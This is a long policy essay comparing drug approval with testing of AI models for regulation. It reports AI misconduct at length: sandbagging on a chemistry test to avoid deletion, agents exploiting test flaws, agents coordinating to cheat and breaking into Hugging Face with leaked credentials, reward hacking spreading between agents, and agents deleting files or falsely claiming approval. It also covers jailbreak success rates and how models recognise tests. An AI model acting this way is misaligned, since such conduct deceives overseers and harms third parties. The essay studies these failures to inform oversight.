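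METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used a faster design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them up to eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot had only one task, but it measured what a new model adds to one that people already have, and a regulator could get that kind of answer before the model went out of date. The design would be harder to use in a biology laboratory, where cells take days to grow.

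### "Getting harder to measure"

METR is better known for its "time horizons". It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model try the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

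METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated the plot with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. But the full title of METR's report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and METR's earlier publications show why.

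METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. When models began to complete most of these tasks, METR had too few failures to base estimates on. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a set of tasks that can measure horizons four times as long as that of today's best model will be sufficient for only about eight months.

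Outsiders who rechecked the method trust its trend more than its individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

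Forecasters can tolerate this uncertainty because the trend is still clear, but an approval rule depends on each model's actual horizon. If a law had required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 20 hours, a regulator could not have determined from METR's interval whether Opus 4.6 was above the threshold.

Work without a checkable answer is harder still to score. In one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and the score was the judgment of a few METR staff. According to Newsroom America's summary, the staff considered none of the designs useful, but newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. Those two claims are hard to reconcile.

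Newsroom America also reports OpenAI's finding that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps show how far a surrogate can be from performance on real work, but they don't show that METR's own measurements were wrong by that much, because the figures use an 80% success rate and extrapolations by other people.

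### Examining medical AI like a student

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI tries to solve this problem for medical devices. According to the paper, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". The FDA instead suggests an approach that resembles a doctor's training, since medical schools can't test a student on every possible patient either.

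Testing would start with something like a board exam, possibly run by independent examiners, covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication, and whether the device performs equally well across patient groups. The device would then be tested on real cases, which might mean old records for a low-risk device and a trial run in a clinic for a riskier one. The FDA suggests comparing its performance with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. Monitoring would continue after the device went on sale.

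The paper also sorts devices by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers have doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

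The proposal is workable in principle because a medical device still has an intended use and a group of patients, and it can be compared with the median clinician. Its weak point is the exam, which is another surrogate. An early version of ChatGPT had reached a passing score on the American medical licensing exam by 2023, but hospitals still need doctors. Exams work fairly well for students because examiners know from long experience what people who pass can do, and because students also spend years under supervision. Models have a different pattern of strengths, which METR calls "jagged", so a model that answers the hard questions may fail an easy one. The real-world stage is therefore the more valuable part of the plan.

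A regulator would first have to choose which profession to test a general-purpose model for. It could test the same model in medicine, law and programming, but each exam would need its own examiners and its own standard of competence.

### The two sciences compared

| | Drug testing | Testing of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed methods | Randomised trials with a main endpoint named beforehand | Early guidance; developers mostly choose their own tests |
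| Known failure types | Standard checks for damage to the liver, heart and other organs | Lists of feared dangers, few of them with a proven warning sign |
| Reference standards | Purified samples that laboratories use to check a drug's identity and strength | Few if any validated benchmarks for judging new ones |
| Reviewers | Career specialists who see the whole application | Small teams, often with limited access |
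| Replication | Further trials, and FDA statisticians who rerun the company's analysis | Cheap repeat tests, but each new model needs its own |

Testing for liver damage is the clearest example of mature drug testing. A drug that causes liver failure in a few users may not do so in anyone in a trial, but doctors know the warning sign. In its 2009 guidance, the FDA tells companies to look for patients whose blood contains more than three times the normal limit of certain liver enzymes and more than twice the normal limit of bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes. If nothing else explains the pattern, roughly one in ten such patients can be expected to die or need a transplant. Two cases in a trial are enough to raise serious doubts about a drug. Another sign of maturity is the subfield, mentioned by Carpenter and Ezell, that studies how cancer drugs affect the heart.

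AI testers have no warning sign with a similar record of predicting harm. They can measure whether a model answers virology questions better than last year's model, but not how many more people could make a virus with its help. Unlike a liver in a drug trial, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Government institutes have started to write down methods. CAISI published a draft guide in January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The guide helps laboratories get comparable scores, but they can't use it to determine which score is safe.

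Access is another difference. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it saw confidential evidence, but Anthropic could redact what METR published. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they rested on redacted material, but other researchers can't check the reasoning. Staff are also scarce. METR says that evaluating one model usually takes at least a week or two, and its public list of models without a measurement has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

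One advantage of AI testing is that testers can give the same model the same task a thousand times, or change one word and try again, whereas a drug trial can't return a patient to the day before treatment. METR, for example, does six independent runs of each task. If someone found a good measure of danger, collecting the data would be far cheaper than in medicine.

### Could approval come before the science?

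Supporters of approval reply that drug science was also immature when the FDA got its veto, and on standards of evidence they are largely right. In 1962 Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but the FDA did not publish a regulation defining them until 1970, so it was still learning what good evidence was while it was using its veto. Expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences also had to review the effectiveness of thousands of drugs that companies had put on sale since 1938 with evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

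A slow answer from the FDA was still useful, because a tablet that went on sale in 1950 contained the same molecule when review panels examined it in the late 1960s. An AI regulator that took eight years to define the evidence it required would be defining it for models that had long since disappeared. Doctors in 1962 could also recognise the outcome a trial was supposed to measure, because they had seen patients recover and die. And the FDA did not have to produce the science alone. Carpenter and Ezell note that its ideas about phased testing drew heavily on cancer research, especially at the government-funded National Cancer Institute.

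A regulator could therefore begin with a narrow veto, based on a few claims that testers know how to examine, such as whether a model helps novices with specified laboratory tasks, and fund better methods in the meantime. It would have much less basis for judging the model as a whole.

The most useful next step would be to validate a benchmark as cardiologists would, by checking it against outcomes. Researchers could score ten models of different strength on the same biology benchmarks, then test each model in a trial like Hong's, using harmless tasks. With 320 people per model and one shared control group, that would take about 3,500 participants, compared with 2,191 in Journavx's two main trials. If people using higher-scoring models reliably did better in the laboratory, a regulator could test the next model in days and have some idea what its score meant. If they didn't, approving models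 on benchmark scores would repeat the mistake doctors made with encainide and flecainide.

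## Abilities that tests before release can miss

Even a benchmark that reliably predicted harm would mislead a regulator if a model could do more than its score suggested. Researchers have similarly discovered effects of drugs long after they went on sale. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but researchers didn't link it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, until around 1980. By the end of that decade, large trials had also shown that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing birth defects, to treat a complication of leprosy.

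But aspirin already had these effects in 1899, and finding them took decades of clinical work. Users can get new abilities out of a model's unchanged weights in an afternoon by writing better instructions or connecting a new tool. Medicine's nearest equivalent is probably a drug combination, such as suzetrigine taken with an antifungal. Vertex could test likely combinations in advance, but an AI developer can't test its model with software that nobody has written yet.

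### Abilities that appear with scale

Developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they find it harder to predict which tasks it will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and far better than chance above it, so tests of the smaller models didn't show that larger ones would have the ability.

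Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers scored the answers, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Steady improvement can look like a sudden jump when a test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%.

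Later research gives some support to both sides. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2025 study that used smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. These made five common benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's computation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), however, reports abrupt changes in miniature models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a jump on a graph as something that still needs explaining. The scoring may have caused it, the model may have formed a new internal mechanism, or the jump may be a transition that is gradual in any real model but gets sharper as models grow.

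Schaeffer's reply should reassure forecasters more than regulators. Somebody following a ten-step laboratory procedure also needs every step to work, so a model that improves steadily can still become useful to them quite suddenly. Forecasters still have to know which ability to forecast.

Unpredicted abilities matter most for a check before training, such as the "Training Authorization" in *Certified Safe*, because such a check relies on forecasts. By release, the model exists, and testers can try it on any task they have thought of.

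### How much better elicitation adds

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, including tools, scaffolds and better prompts. They measured each gain by how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

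These estimates are out of date, but they show a weakness in laws that use a computation threshold. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would perform on the relevant benchmark like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but its training computation would still be below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53.

Britain's AI Security Institute has since measured one part of the gap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI use many more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than published tests usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and software summarised their earlier work when it became too long.

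| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Expanded limit, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks done with typed computer commands) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
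| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Still, the same weights scored about 12 points higher on average because the testers raised a limit. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

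On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger limit added 15.5 points when the software told models whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when it didn't. Such feedback is a particular concern in computer security, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked and can try again. The institute had earlier run ten models on 71 hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit.

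Scaffolds may add less to the strongest models. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that solved about 74% of a well-known set of software repairs, and a separate experiment in which tools added 3.3 points and long-term memory added 5.6. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, which then performed closer to much stronger models. The scaffolds helped less when the model receiving them was stronger.

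McFadyen and colleagues found the opposite pattern for computing time, with newer models generally reaching higher scores at large token limits. This is probably because a scaffold mostly supplies what a weak model lacks, whereas extra time lets a strong model use abilities it already has. If so, tests before release can still miss abilities as models improve. And if a strong new model can write scaffolds for older ones, one company's release can make another company's model riskier after a regulator has approved it.

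### When a model appears to recognise a test

A model's behaviour during a test can make the result hard to interpret, even if the model hides nothing. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied instead on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

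Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call "sandbagging", can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately failed the test. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sometimes underperformed to avoid losing abilities, though it was deceptive less often than o3.

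The chemistry test gave o3 a reason to fail, so it shows that underperformance is possible, not that it is common. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and generally saw no sign of underperformance. But the absence of visible signs is fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it.

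Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, can also mislead because the model may recognise that it is being tested. O'Brien reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. References to being tested appeared in the model's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

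It is still unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal workings largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. The research summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found effects that differ between models in size and direction. OpenAI notes that a model might even look worse than it is, because it behaves carelessly in what it takes for a toy environment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

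Double-blind drug trials deal with a similar problem. OpenAI tried a comparable form of blinding by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, so that the test looked like ordinary work. Astra's reasoning still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. The 9.6% rate is far below the rate in Apollo's tests, although the tasks were very different.

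### A lower bound where a regulator needs an upper bound

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model didn't succeed that day with the tools and instructions it was given. A test therefore gives a lower bound on ability. To approve a model as safe, a regulator needs an upper bound that will hold for as long as people use the model.

Suppose a regulator refuses any model that completes more than half of a set of simulated break-ins. Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, completes 42% and is approved. In March a customer gives it ten times as many tokens, and it completes 51%. In June someone publishes a scaffold that raises its score to 58%. The developer has changed nothing, so it has no update to submit, but Larch would now fail the test.

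A drug trial can put an upper limit on how common a side effect is. If none of the 1,130 patients who took Journavx in Phase III had a certain side effect, the FDA could be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 375. The calculation assumes that future patients resemble the ones in the trial, which is often roughly true. It won't work for 1,130 failed attempts to get dangerous help from a model, because later attempts won't resemble the testers'. Users will copy whichever method works best, including methods that people invent after the test. A regulator could therefore test for the right danger, such as help with break-ins, and still wrongly conclude that the model won't provide it.

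### How a regulator could respond

A regulator could add a safety margin, for example by refusing any model that scores above 35% when the dangerous level is 50%. The right size is hard to choose. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that a margin of 12 points could be too small for mathematics and needlessly strict for software repair. Margins can also inconvenience users. Anthropic chose a wider one for the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1, and accepts that the filters will block some harmless requests.

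Researchers could estimate the margin better by keeping the weights of several older models and retesting them every six months with the best methods then available. Any rise in scores would come from better elicitation alone. A 15-point margin would last about three years if scores rose by five points a year, but only one year if they rose by 15. No fixed margin protects against deliberate underperformance, though, because a model doing this could get almost any score.

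Instead of a single score, the regulator could also ask for a curve showing how performance rises with computing time. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this format, which resembles the dose comparisons in a Phase II trial. Approval could then cover a hosted model only up to a stated token limit, much as a drug's label states a dose. Users might get around the limit by splitting a task between several accounts, and nobody could enforce it for an open-weight model.

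Better-funded testing would also narrow the gap. METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), and it still treats its time horizons as lower bounds. By comparison, Apollo had only three days to test Astra. Supporters of a veto have a good argument here, since a regulator could refuse to decide until its testers had enough time and access. Under its agreement with METR, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR warned against treating its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight.

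A regulator could check the testers too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, training some to underperform on tests and leaving others as decoys. A second team then had to identify the ones trained to underperform. If a testing agency couldn't pass a similar exercise, a regulator would have little reason to trust its assurance that a real model had shown its full abilities.

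Evidence from inside the model could help when its behaviour is misleading. O'Brien points out that much of what researchers know about underperformance comes from reading models' written reasoning. But this source may be getting less dependable. OpenAI asked models to control what they wrote in their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words. In passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

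Anthropic has started using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 gave sensible support to a user who had become dependent on it. The tool's output described the conversation as a scoring exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases, the output suggested that the model thought its surroundings were fake and knowingly failed the test.

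A regulator can use such readouts to identify which results to distrust. But they don't show the most a model could do with better tools, and Anthropic says a sufficiently clever model might fool the company's assessment. Outside testers would also need access to a model's internal workings, which developers don't routinely give them.

The remaining option is to retest when methods improve. An approval could expire after a year, or the regulator could reopen it when somebody publishes a much better scaffold. Anthropic already commits to regular evaluations. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

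Retesting is probably the most useful of these measures because nobody has to predict future methods. However, the regulator needs enough staff to keep retesting old models while new ones arrive. Retesting is also much more useful for a hosted model, because its provider can tighten its filters or lower its token limit the same day. If the weights are public, the regulator may learn that a model is dangerous too late to do much about it.

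## Deliberate misuse and models that act on their own

A regulator that knew everything a model could do would still have to predict what people would use it for and what it would do when working alone. These questions mostly don't arise in drug trials, because patients usually take the drug as instructed.

### Why a small failure rate doesn't stop an attacker

A drug trial estimates harm under ordinary use. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 stays about that rare however many people take the drug, because nobody is trying to cause it. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can try again after every refusal. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, gives dangerous help in one of every million ordinary conversations. That rate mostly reflects how few people ask for such help, so it doesn't reliably predict what happens when someone keeps asking.

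If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives realistic values for *p*. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers seeking help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of attempts. For biological weapons the figure was 2.9%, and for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon it was 6.2%. The lowest rate in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026 was 0.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

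| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.9% | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

The results of Gray Swan's contest make the assumption of independence doubtful. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, only about 6% of participants who sent 100 messages would never succeed. In fact, 74% of all participants never did. Some probably gave up after a few messages, but skill and the choice of model must matter too.

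Suppose that only 26% of attackers are skilled, and that they succeed in about 11% of attempts while the rest never succeed. The average is still 2.8%. After 50 attempts, the simple formula gives a random attacker a 76% chance of success, but the true figure is about 26%, and more attempts barely raise it. This is some comfort to a regulator worried about one particular person, but much less if 20 people are trying, because the chance that at least one of them is skilled is more than 99%.

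A provider can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1.4% chance per attempt has about a 25% chance of succeeding first. Identity checks make it harder to open another account. These measures don't work when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Someone who gets an answer from a model may still be unable to build a weapon. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices struggled in the laboratory even with the filters off. Still, a regulator judging safeguards should ask how much work a skilled attacker needs to defeat them and how likely the provider is to notice before the attacker succeeds, because an average failure rate doesn't measure either.

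### OxyContin and the shift to heroin

Medicine's closest parallel to the deliberate misuse of AI is the abuse of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each tablet held a large dose of oxycodone and released it over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed the tablet got the whole dose at once. The original label wrongly described the drug as having a lower potential for abuse. FDA officials had expected the slow release to make it less attractive to abusers, but that reasoning was sound only for people who swallowed the tablet whole.

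In April 2010 the FDA approved a version of OxyContin that is hard to crush or dissolve, and in August Purdue stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. By 2014, OxyContin misuse had fallen by about 40% in a national survey. But over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

Timing alone doesn't prove that the new tablet was responsible, because states were also cracking down on opioids in other ways. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states. Before the change, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablet drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

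Until 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, but from 2011 they rose faster in the high-misuse states. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the increase, which suggests that the change to OxyContin caused it, rather than some broader policy. For each percentage point by which the new tablet reduced misuse, heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the change may explain up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on overdose deaths.

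Evans and colleagues, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar result by looking for sudden breaks in the trends. Heroin deaths began rising in the month after the switch, and one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new tablet prevented. Later research, summarised in NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, found a worse result over a longer period, with overall overdose rates rising in places where people had misused the original tablet.

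*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that some users first switched to Opana ER, a similar legal opioid that people could still crush. By January 2012, the increase in Opana ER sales equalled about 41% of the national fall in OxyContin use. Opana ER's maker introduced a crush-resistant version the next month, and states where the drug had been popular then saw another wave of heroin deaths.

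The FDA can weigh misuse when it judges an opioid's benefits and harms, but a regulator that looked only at the new tablet would have counted it as a success. AI safeguards could have the same problem. If a regulator makes one developer strengthen its filters, attackers can move to a model with weaker ones. In Gray Swan's November contest, the weakest model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed in 11.4% of attempts, nearly 40 times as often as GPT-6.1 Terra.

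The comparison probably makes AI look worse than it is, though. Many OxyContin users were dependent on opioids and needed a substitute, and the one they found was deadlier. An attacker who abandons a well-protected frontier model will often have to settle for a less capable one. It therefore makes sense to strengthen safeguards on the most capable models first, as long as poorly protected models remain much less capable. A regulator would have to keep monitoring the whole market, not just the model under review, to check that this gap persists.

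### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents can also do harm when nobody intends it. A drug acts in one body and works the same way whether or not the patient's neighbour takes it. The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions, its tools and the other agents it can reach.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The account below comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

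OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The model most involved in the break-in was an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But the sandboxes shared a store of software packages that did not keep users' activity separate. Some of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw could not be used in the way the benchmark required. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the shared store and began leaving messages there. From the evening of 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

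Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. They didn't submit them because they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to defeat it, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

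On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for data on Hugging Face that might reveal how the scoring worked. By the afternoon of 11 July they could run their own code on its servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical and outside their assigned task, but also gave helping their "peers" as a reason to take part. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July.

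METR's account has limits. The investigators could not question the internal model, and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The examples METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. METR also did not investigate agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, which OpenAI has disclosed.

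### What a test of one model could have shown

Testing the models one at a time could have given some warning. METR's June evaluation had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in tests. Testers could also have given the internal model an impossible task and watched whether it reported the problem or looked for a way around it. They could have measured how good each model was at breaking into computers, too.

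A test with only one agent running could not have revealed a message board. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. The shared store, the broken tasks and the exposed credentials were also part of the environment, so testing the model elsewhere would not have revealed them.

A group can also change how its members behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on "reward hacking", which means cheating to pass an automatic check. Agents received programming problems with one faulty check, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, 4% when they could see only honest work, and 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

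In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one comparison, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two.

The most awkward result for a regulator is that the models' ranking reversed after agents saw an accepted cheat. Before they saw one, 9% of agents using GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 17% of those using the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Afterwards, the rates were 86% and 58%. A regulator that tested only the first situation would have preferred GPT-4.1, which cheated more in the second.

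But some models may behave well in both. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules in every case, and reported the faulty check all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work, which a regulator could easily require. The results would still depend on the task. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

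### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for agents doing ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

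| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

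Differences this large are useful to a buyer, and probably to a regulator. OpenAI's newest models also did well on this kind of test only months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That may be a real improvement, though newer models may also be better at recognising tests. If real work resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, would cheat about 80 times a day at a company that gave it 10,000 tasks a day, though most of the cheats would presumably be minor.

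Evidence suggests that models misbehave in real work as well as in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used agents to write software. In around 2% of sessions, the agent made severe attempts to evade monitoring, and in a similar share it severely misrepresented its success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their changes.

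A cheating rate also depends on what people tell the agent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Detailed prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. A regulator that approved a model based on its cheating rate would therefore have to specify the instructions as well.

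### What a regulator could approve instead

One response to these problems is to approve the deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. This fits the evidence from Vaid and Kouremetis, since the same weights behaved very differently in different set-ups. It might also have helped in July, because a reviewer of OpenAI's plans for the ExploitGym runs could have asked whether the sandboxes were really separate and might have found the shared store.

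The difficulty is the number of systems, since one popular model may be part of thousands of products. Approved systems can also interact, as when a supplier's agent negotiates with a customer's agent, and a regulator may have examined them only separately.

Approving a model by level of access would need fewer reviews. Larch might start with permission only to answer questions. Its developer would need more evidence before letting it use tools in a sandbox, still more before letting it act on the open internet, and the most before letting it work in large groups of agents. Access levels would also help against misuse, because a provider could reserve detailed help with virology for laboratories it had checked, leaving far fewer people able to attempt misuse.

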